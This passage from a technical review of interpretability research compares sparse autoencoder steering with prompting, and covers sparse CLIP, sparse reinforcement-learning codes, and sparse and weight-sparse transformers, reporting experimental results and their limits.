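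Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the descriptions were a bigger problem. They matched SAE units to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A unit got the label "baseball", for example, if it was active often enough in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others. With these labels, SAE steering did about as well on several of the sites as LoRA had done in AxBench.

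Their method also used output scores, but leaving these out made only a modest difference. This suggests that better labels can produce much of the improvement that Arad and colleagues attribute to choosing output features. However, the method needs labelled data, so it loses the main advantage of an SAE. It also keeps only the units that match a tag well, so it doesn't show that an SAE can steer towards any concept a user might want. Prompting's scores also rose with the new labels and stayed above those of SAE steering.

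Choosing several units can be harder than choosing one. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), picking the units with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour gives suboptimal results. Other units whose atoms point in a similar direction to a probe can steer about as well, perhaps because the SAE has split one feature among them.

### Side effects

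AxBench measured only two kinds of side effect, poor fluency and failure to address the request. Stronger edits made answers less relevant to the request with every steering method. Steering can also change behaviour that AxBench did not measure. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark covering nine aspects of safety, reports that changing one safety behaviour routinely affects others.

In the broadest recent comparison, from October 2026, Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, two of them based on SAEs, on the same two Gemma 2 models. They checked whether the concept appeared and measured effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. They also varied the strength of each adjustable method, since a single setting could make a method look unusually good or bad.

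No activation steering method made the model express the target concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects overall. On the larger model, one method that trained its edits on examples raised the concept rating by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered the other scores by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Methods trained this way generally had better trade-offs than the others, which included the SAE methods. With unfamiliar kinds of prompts, steering often still produced the concept, but the side effects tended to get worse.

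This is strong evidence against using SAE steering as a general replacement for prompting, at least in these models, but it doesn't rule out narrower uses. Wu and colleagues cite work in which Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, in its code. No alternative tested in that work gave more control for the same loss of other abilities.

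Prompting also has weaknesses that these scores don't capture. Users can sometimes persuade a model to ignore its instructions, and a prompt has no setting for making a behaviour slightly stronger. Jørgensen and Hansen add that the comparison can seem unfair, because developers train models to follow prompts. The unfairness matters little to someone who just wants a model to behave differently, but it matters more to a researcher using steering to check what a unit represents, since a prompt can't test that. Jørgensen and Hansen see research as the better use for feature steering, which they call "controlled damage" to the model.

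Choosing units carefully may avoid some of the damage. Duan added the atoms of 300 units in each of four language models, one at a time. Duan then measured whether each edit pushed the model's predictions in a consistent direction across different texts, and how much it disturbed other SAE units in a later layer relative to its effect on the predictions.

Duan then tried to predict both from information available before steering, such as how many other atoms pointed in similar directions. In GPT-2 Small, the units predicted to be well behaved were more consistent on new texts and disturbed other units less. In Pythia-70M they were reliably better only on consistency, and in Llama 3.1 8B only on disturbance. The gain in Gemma 2 2B was smaller. The most useful predictors also differed between models, so anyone using this method would have to repeat the measurements for each new model and SAE.

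### Using features to make decisions

A control system could also read SAE units, without editing them, to decide whether the model should help, refuse or ask for more information. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) studies how much such a system loses if it reads only a few units.

One of their examples involves two requests to SmolLM2, a small language model. Both switched off the same two selected units, so a system that saw only those units couldn't tell them apart. The table shows losses based on human ratings, where lower is better:

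| Request | Ask for more information | Refuse | Help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An acknowledgement, an accessible meeting and a referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0 |
| Fabricated supporting documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

A system that could tell the requests apart would help with the first and refuse the second, for an average loss of 0.05. If it has to treat them alike, it does best by refusing both, which raises the average loss to about 0.31. Better training can't fix this, because the system lacks the information it needs to tell the requests apart.

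Li and Shen picked this pair to illustrate the problem. Across their full sets of SmolLM2 requests, using only two on-off units raised the lowest achievable average loss by 0.03 to 0.12. The complete sparse code might have kept the missing information, but a rule that used thousands of units would be harder for a person to check than one that used two.

### Editing image representations

Edits have worked well in some image tasks where the concept is simple and easy to name. CLIP is a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) rewrites CLIP's image vectors as sparse sums of word vectors.

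Their dictionary consists of CLIP's own vectors for 10,000 common words and 5,000 common two-word phrases, such as "birthday party", so it needs no training or labels. CLIP places images and text in somewhat different regions, so the method first adjusts for this difference. It then solves the usual sparse coding problem for each image, with an L1 penalty and no negative values. The resulting codes typically have 5 to 20 active entries, each already labeled with its word or phrase.

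Bhalla and colleagues tested editing by setting the entries for glasses and eyewear to zero in vectors representing photographs of celebrities. They then classified the photographs by comparing the edited vectors with written descriptions. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88 to 69 per cent, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97 to 96 per cent. With a trained linear classifier, glasses accuracy fell from 88 to 59 per cent and gender accuracy from 89 to 85 per cent.

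The edits therefore mostly affected the intended concept. The classifiers still did better than chance on glasses, probably because some information about glasses remained in other entries. The test also covered only one other property, so it doesn't show that everything else about the faces was unchanged.

The sparse codes also leave out part of what CLIP represents. Their reconstructions were often no closer to the original vectors than those from a random dictionary. Even so, the codes kept much of CLIP's classification accuracy and did better than random or learned dictionaries at matching images with captions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the codes keep the meaning of an image and lose other details. Losing those details is acceptable for classification but could matter for tasks that need them.

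The same kind of edit can change search results. Many search systems represent a query and each document as dense vectors, q and v, and rank documents by the dot product q · v. Adding a direction d, scaled by c, to the query changes each document's score by c (d · v). Suppose two recipes score 0.80 and 0.75, and their dot products with a garlic direction are 0.1 and 0.4. With c = 0.5, the scores become 0.85 and 0.95, so the second recipe moves to the top. But an onion recipe's score would also rise if its vector overlapped with the garlic direction, so a reliable edit still needs a direction specific to garlic.

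### Control in reinforcement learning

"Control" has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment and learns from rewards which actions to take. Sparse codes can help the agent learn, whether or not anyone can interpret them.

Many agents estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward they can expect after taking it. Suppose the network's last hidden layer gives a situation s the code φ(s), and the estimated value is a weighted sum of that code. If the estimate is too low by an amount δ, a learning step of size η changes the weights by ηδφ(s). The estimate for another situation t then changes by

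ηδ φ(s) · φ(t)

The dot product is zero if the two codes share no active units, and usually larger if the codes are dense. This overlap is the interference in Földiák's table, and it can be especially harmful here because the agent learns from its own estimates. To update its estimate of one situation's value, the agent adds the reward it received to its estimate for the next situation. If interference has distorted the estimate for the next situation, the error spreads to the one being updated.

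*The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues, 2018) compared a sparse network with an ordinary ReLU network on four simple tasks, including driving an underpowered car up a hill and catching falling objects. An added penalty during training kept most of the 256 units in the sparse network's final hidden layer inactive. Both networks first learned to predict values from a fixed set of experience. The researchers then froze all but the last layer, and the agent learned to act by adjusting that layer after every step.

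The ordinary network did poorly on all four tasks and learned nothing on the catching task. The sparse network learned all four and did about as well as tile coding, a sparse code designed by hand.

Liu and colleagues counted the active units shared by pairs of situations in Puddle World, where the agent has to cross a plane while avoiding puddles. Pairs shared an average of 8.8 active units in the sparse network and 54.0 in the ordinary one. If every active unit had a value of 1, correcting an error of 1 in one situation with a step size of 0.01 would change the estimate for another by about 0.09 in the sparse network and 0.54 in the ordinary one. The sparse network's estimates also settled near the true values.

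Other ways to prevent overfitting didn't work as consistently. An L1 penalty on the weights, which encourages sparse connections, raised the number of shared units to 142.5. Dropout lowered it to 31.2 in Puddle World, the only task where dropout worked well. These results support the explanation that sparse activations helped by reducing interference, and make it less likely that just any extra penalty would have done the same.

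But reconstruction alone may not give an agent the right sparse code. *Learning Sparse Representations in Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Coding* (Le, Kumaraswamy and White, 2017) found that the dictionary worked much better when it was trained both to reconstruct observations and to predict values. If an agent has to catch a small ball, a code trained only for reconstruction may leave out the ball, just as the one-bit code recorded only the wall.

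The four tasks in the 2018 study were small, and freezing the code made them easier to study than a system that learns its code while acting. Larger systems often reduce the instability by using an older copy of the network, called a target network, to compute the estimates they learn from. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that sparse codes could make target networks less necessary, but they don't show that sparse codes would work better in large systems.

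## Can models be trained with sparse representations without losing accuracy?

Liu and colleagues made their reinforcement-learning network sparse during training, whereas an SAE is used to look for a sparse code in a dense model after training. Some researchers now also train image and language models to be sparse. If this works, nobody has to extract features afterwards, there is no reconstruction error, and editing a unit changes a number that the model itself uses.

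Most researchers expect training with sparse representations to reduce accuracy, because a model without superposition should need more units to do equally well. The size of the drop depends on what the comparison holds fixed, since a sparse model that matches a dense one in accuracy may be much wider or take far more computation to train.

### Sparse CLIP

CLIP learns from images and their captions. It computes the cosine similarity between the code of each image in a batch and the code of every caption. It multiplies the similarities by a number called the logit scale and turns the results into probabilities. Training raises the probability of the right caption for each image, and of the right image for each caption.

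Qin and colleagues changed this method by adding a ReLU after the last layer, so that codes can't contain negative numbers, and making that layer 72 times wider, from 768 units to 55,296. They did not add a sparsity penalty.

The zeros appear because training pushes the codes of unrelated images and captions apart. Codes with negative values can have a dot product of zero while using all the same units, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. The terms can't cancel when codes are non-negative, so the dot product is zero only if the codes share no active units. Training therefore leads unrelated inputs to use different units.

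Qin and colleagues tested the ReLU and the wider layer separately on a smaller model, trained on 15 million image-caption pairs. Adding the ReLU without widening the layer lowered accuracy, presumably because there weren't enough units to keep unrelated inputs apart. Widening the layer without the ReLU left every unit active and didn't improve accuracy. With both changes, accuracy rose as the layer got wider, while the number of active units levelled off.

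Qin and colleagues also tried the two standard ways of making a code sparse, an L1 penalty and a TopK rule that kept 512 units. Both gave lower accuracy than the ReLU alone. They suggest that these methods cut the number of active units too early, before the model has learned which ones it needs, whereas the ReLU lets sparsity develop gradually. Similarly, Makhzani and Frey had to lower the number of active units slowly in 2013 to stop some from dying. The test by Qin and colleagues shows that abrupt sparsity is harmful, but they didn't try lowering K gradually, which might have avoided the loss of accuracy.

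Researchers can still adjust the number of active units by limiting the logit scale, and a lower limit gives sparser codes. Qin and colleagues say they have no complete explanation for this. One plausible reason is that a lower scale forces the model to separate its codes more. At a scale of 100, a lead of 0.1 in cosine similarity makes the right caption e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as a wrong one. At a scale of 40, the same lead makes it only e⁴, or about 55, times as likely, and the model needs a lead of 0.25 to reach the same ratio as before. Non-negative codes can get that lead by sharing fewer active units with the wrong captions. Accuracy fell substantially when the limit was as low as 20.

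### Accuracy on images

For the main experiment, Qin and colleagues trained one dense and two sparse versions of a larger model, ViT-L/14, on 2.2 billion image-caption pairs. The sparse versions had logit scale limits of 50 and 40. Most of the tests were zero-shot, meaning the model picks the written category description closest to the image, without training on labelled examples.

| Test | Dense | Sparse | Sparser |
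| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of units active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Average of six general classification tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet (one of the six) | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| ImageNet-A (one of the six) | 67.8% | 71.9% | 70.9% |
| Average of six fine-grained tests | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| Naming the object in a marked box | 53.3% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Finding the right image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
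| Finding the right caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

The two averages suggest that the sparse and dense models were about equally accurate at classification. The sparse model's half-point gain on the general tests is weak evidence that sparsity helped, because it comes mostly from ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs. Without ImageNet-A, the sparse model would be about 0.2 points behind the dense one.

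Sparsity clearly did some harm to retrieval, where the model had to rank the right image or caption first. The sparser of the two sparse models did worse at finding both images and captions. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparse codes mostly capture a picture's main subject, while the captions in this test often describe several things. This would also explain why the sparse models were better at naming a single object in a box.

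### Is the comparison fair?

With 0.66 per cent of its 55,296 units active, the sparse code uses about 365 units for an average image, roughly half the 768 in the dense code. Qin and colleagues measured averages of 386 and 469 for the same model on two other image collections.

The positions of the active units also carry information. There are about 2³²⁰⁰ ways to choose 365 units from 55,296, so the positions alone can carry about 3,200 bits. Storing each active unit as a 16-bit value and a 16-bit position takes 11,680 bits, while storing the dense code at 16 bits per value takes 12,288. The sparse code may therefore hold as much information about a picture as the dense one, even though it is much longer and has far more zeros, which makes it less surprising that the model stayed accurate.

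The sparse model's wider layer also adds 14 per cent more parameters to the part of the model that processes images, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether any gains come from those parameters or from sparsity. Their small-scale test of a wide layer without ReLU doesn't settle this, because without ReLU every output is a weighted sum of the same 768 numbers, so the extra parameters can do little. A stronger control would be a dense model with an equally wide ReLU layer, followed by a layer that reduces the output back to 768 numbers.

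Sparse CLIP makes only its output sparse. The method does not make the earlier layers sparse or readable, so it helps show what the output represents about an image but not how the model computed that output.

### Are the units readable?

Qin and colleagues measured readability with a score called Clarity. A unit's Clarity is the average similarity between all pairs of images that activate it, measured with OpenAI's original CLIP model. On a sample of their training images, the two sparse models scored 0.542 and 0.557, while two existing SAEs for CLIP scored 0.509 and 0.450. The baseline for the whole dataset was 0.422. On ImageNet, the order was similar but the gaps were smaller. The sparse models scored 0.549 and 0.559, both SAEs scored about 0.52, and the baseline was 0.485.

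This is reasonable evidence that the units respond to consistent kinds of images. It is weaker evidence that training for sparsity works better than an SAE, because other researchers trained those SAEs on models other than Qin and colleagues' dense model. Clarity also favours narrow units. If a unit for dogs split into one for each breed, the images for each unit would look more alike and the clarity score would rise, even if "dog" was the more useful concept.

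A clearer advantage of Sparse CLIP is that most of its units respond to both images and text, whereas earlier SAEs trained on CLIP's codes mostly found units that respond to only one. In Sparse CLIP, a unit adds to the match between an image and a caption only if it is active for both, so training rewards units that represent the same thing in each.

This makes the units easy to name. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the text half of the model to find the words that activated each unit most. One unit responded to the name David Beckham and to photographs of him. Earlier in training, the same unit had responded to goatees and then to Ryan Gosling.

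To test steering, they connected the sparser model to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, and asked it to name the main subject of each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. They switched off the units most active for the correct label and switched on those most active for a randomly chosen label. The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the random one. Changing one or two units worked well at a moderate strength, but stronger edits to more units often made the model produce abnormally long answers. The units therefore affect what the language model writes, but the experiment doesn't show that sparse training makes steering easier, because it didn't include a dense model steered by another method for comparison.

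### Choosing the number of zeros in advance

Sparse CLIP controls the number of active units only indirectly, whereas *Rectified LpJEPA*, by Kuang and colleagues, sets a target for it. Like other self-supervised methods that compare two altered versions of a picture, Rectified LpJEPA needs a term in its training loss that stops every picture from getting the same code. In an earlier method, LeJEPA, this term requires the codes as a whole to follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, which makes them dense.

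Kuang and colleagues changed the target. They draw numbers from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, set the negative ones to zero, and train the model's codes to have the same distribution. A unit in the target is active when μ + σz is above zero, where z is a standard Gaussian number. This happens with probability Φ(μ/σ), where Φ gives the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below a given value. With d units, the expected number of active ones is therefore

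d · Φ(μ/σ)

Half the units should be active at μ/σ = 0, and 5 per cent, or about 102 of 2,048, should be active at μ/σ = −1.645.

Comparing two distributions directly is difficult when they have thousands of dimensions, so the method compares them along many random directions. For each direction, it computes the dot product with every code in the batch and with an equal number of target samples, then sorts the two lists of results and compares them in order. If the dot products are 0.9, 0 and 0.4 for three codes and 0, 0.7 and 0.2 for three target samples, the sorted lists are (0, 0.4, 0.9) and (0, 0.2, 0.7). Training reduces the average squared difference between the lists, which is about 0.03 in this example.

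Kuang and colleagues tested increasingly sparse codes on CIFAR-100. Accuracy declined slowly as the share of zeros rose, and fell sharply only beyond about 95 per cent. With 95 per cent zeros, one version already scored lower than the dense LeJEPA, at 59.1 per cent compared with 62.7.

They also trained models on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories. The table shows the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on either the sparse code or the lower layer that researchers usually use for other tasks. The method doesn't force that lower layer to be sparse. The Laplace distribution in the fourth row has a sharper peak than a Gaussian. SimCLR is an older method that, like CLIP, pushes the codes of unrelated inputs apart.

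| Method | Active units expected | Active units measured | Accuracy from the code | Accuracy from the lower layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeJEPA | 100% | 100% | 79.5% | 84.8% |
| Rectified Gaussian, μ/σ = 0 | 50% | 73% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Rectified Gaussian, μ/σ = −2.5 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 67.8% | 82.0% |
| Rectified Laplace, μ = −3 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 71.9% | 82.7% |
| SimCLR | 100% | 100% | 77.9% | 83.4% |
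| SimCLR with a ReLU | not set | 0.9% | 76.9% | 82.6% |

Kuang and colleagues report that the measured sparsity closely follows the formula as μ changes. In these runs, however, the codes were always denser than the formula predicts, by up to 23 percentage points. So μ controls sparsity, but someone who needs a particular number of active units would have to check the result and adjust μ.

Moderate sparsity did not reduce accuracy in *Rectified LpJEPA*, but with only about 1 per cent of units active, its codes were nearly 8 points less accurate than LeJEPA's. SimCLR with a ReLU was slightly sparser, yet only one point less accurate than ordinary SimCLR. Sparse CLIP uses a similar method, so its good results may come more from contrastive training, which pushes unrelated inputs onto different units, than from using images with captions.

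The model has to be trained with the ReLU from the start. When Kuang and colleagues added one to a model trained without it, accuracy dropped sharply. They also ran a shorter test on the full ImageNet, with 1,000 categories. One version slightly outperformed VICReg, a dense method (60.6 per cent versus 60.5), but its target had half the units active, so the test doesn't show how very sparse codes would affect accuracy at that scale.

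### Sparse codes for search

Sparse codes can make image search faster. A search system can store a list of the images that activate each unit, then check only the lists for the units active in the query. Suppose the query and each image have 365 active units out of 55,296, and every unit is active equally often. An unrelated image would share only about 2.4 active units with the query on average, so scoring it would take two or three multiplications instead of 768 for a dense code. Real units aren't equally common, so the saving would be smaller, and Sparse CLIP's retrieval accuracy is also lower. Qin and colleagues also describe an earlier method, STAIR, in which each unit corresponds to a word in a fixed vocabulary. Its codes are easy to read, but they represent a meaning poorly when the vocabulary has no word for it.

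### Sparse activations in language models

Anthropic researchers tried to make the hidden units of language models more readable in 2022 by replacing the usual activation function with softmax linear units. These multiply each response by its share of a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(x)ₖ = xₖ · exp(xₖ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Responses of 4, 1 and 1 become about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05, so a strong response suppresses the weak ones. But the weak ones don't become exactly zero, so later layers can still read them. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) reports that the researchers who introduced the method recognised that it could hide a unit's extra meanings without removing them.

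*Sparse Transformer* uses a strict limit instead. In each feed-forward block, only the K largest hidden activations survive for each token. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small language models on simple children's stories, with different limits and different numbers of hidden units. The prediction loss was approximately

1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of hidden units divided by 256, the length of the vectors between layers. Lowering K from 64 to 8 therefore raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the block 2.3 times wider cancels this out.

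Removing the limit on active units makes a bigger difference. The main sparse model had 8,192 hidden units per block, of which eight were active, and it predicted text only as well as a dense model with 1,024. It was less accurate than a dense model of the same width.

In return, the sparse model's units were much easier to interpret. They included one for loud noises and one for the moral at the end of a story. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 100 units and used it to judge which of 20 new examples would activate the unit. It was right 87 per cent of the time for the sparse model, 61 per cent for the dense model with equal loss and 67 per cent for the dense model with equal width. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The comparison at equal width is the more useful one because it shows that the extra units alone can't explain the improvement.

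Some predictions could also be explained with few hidden units. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven hidden units were enough to reproduce 95 per cent of that probability with all the others switched off. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 units or fewer were enough.

Korznikov and colleagues also used this model to check other methods, since its hidden units are known and mostly readable. They trained an SAE on the output of one block, with the correct dictionary size and number of active units. On average, the closest SAE atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to the output direction of a true unit. The average was 0.71 for a transcoder, which predicts the block's output from its input.

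They then trained a dense block with 1,024 units to imitate the sparse one. A typical dense unit drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse units. One dense unit combined four unrelated sparse units, including one for body parts and one for expressions of time. The superposition hypothesis predicts this mixing, and here the features came from a model trained on language instead of artificial data. But the stories use a small vocabulary and the model has only five layers, so its features are much simpler than those of a large model.

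### Weight-sparse transformers

Sparse activations limit how many units are on at once, but each unit can still have thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with a limit on the number of connections. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually tightened the limit, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. They also kept only a quarter of the activations in most places in the network.

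A unit with few connections can't combine many scattered signals, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many units. To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could do it. They froze every unit outside the circuit at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

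The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One early unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

In another task, the model has to close a list with the right number of brackets, which depends on whether the list is nested inside another. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so the average for two brackets falls from 0.2 over 10 tokens to 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is some of the best evidence that the circuits describe real computation, because it concerned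 the whole model on inputs that hadn't been used to find the circuit.

With the total number of weights held fixed, setting more of them to zero made the model's circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models had a better trade-off, so a large enough sparse model can match a dense one. But Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. In a comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train a new model a downside, which the team accepted because the resulting circuits were so clean.

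In a 2026 follow-up, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori trained similar models on short stories and confirmed that their circuits were usually smaller than those of dense models. But the search for circuits could also find ones that the model doesn't use. As a test, Drori searched for a circuit that answers "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a rule no model would have learned from stories. The search found one with about 30 units that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. A circuit for a real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 units.

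Drori also used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two people had opposite genders in every example used to search for circuits, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81 per cent of the time, so it must mostly have used the first name. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong on these sentences, which means they had learned to choose the opposite of the second person's gender.

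As Drori points out, these results are a problem for the search method, not necessarily for sparse training. Drori also set the removed units to zero instead of their averages, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues' circuit for nested lists has independent support because a prediction based on it came true, but a small circuit that does a task well isn't enough evidence by itself.

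*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids the search by examining the weights one at a time. It found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

### Is this possible at frontier scale?

Whether a model can be trained this way without losing accuracy depends on which part has to be sparse. Sparse CLIP is the strongest result at a realistic size, since it used a practical image model, ViT-L/14, and a large training set, though GPU memory limited its expansion factor to 72. Cetin and colleagues also lost almost no accuracy with their sparse language model, but they wanted speed and didn't train its units to be readable.

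None of these experiments shows that a frontier language model could have readable units throughout and keep its abilities. *Sparse Transformer* suggests that making a model wider can make up for the accuracy lost to sparse activations, but its formula comes from five-layer models, and extending it to models thousands of times larger would be a guess. The outlook is worse for sparse weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still describes models with sparse weights as difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

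Better software would reduce the extra compute that weight sparsity requires but probably wouldn't eliminate it. Training a layer takes three matrix multiplications of similar size. The first computes the layer's output, the second computes the gradients for its inputs, and the third computes the gradients for its weights. Zeros in the weights can save work in the first two. The third multiplies activations by error signals, and Gao and colleagues' method needs the full result to decide which weights to keep. Even if the first two took no time, training would be only about three times faster. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, and that training a frontier model this way is infeasible.

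Training models to have sparse representations may also be less necessary than it seemed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that computations in ordinary language models can be described about as sparsely with hidden units as with SAE features. If so, researchers can trace some circuits without a special model, although a small circuit does not guarantee that each of its units has a single meaning.

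Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, released in 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in larger dense models. They also suggest training a sparse model to imitate a dense one on a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. In a first test, they trained sparse models alongside a four-layer dense model, with linear maps called bridges to translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second edit, which affected whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Deception would be much harder to isolate, because nobody has a reliable set of examples that differ only in whether the model is deceiving someone.
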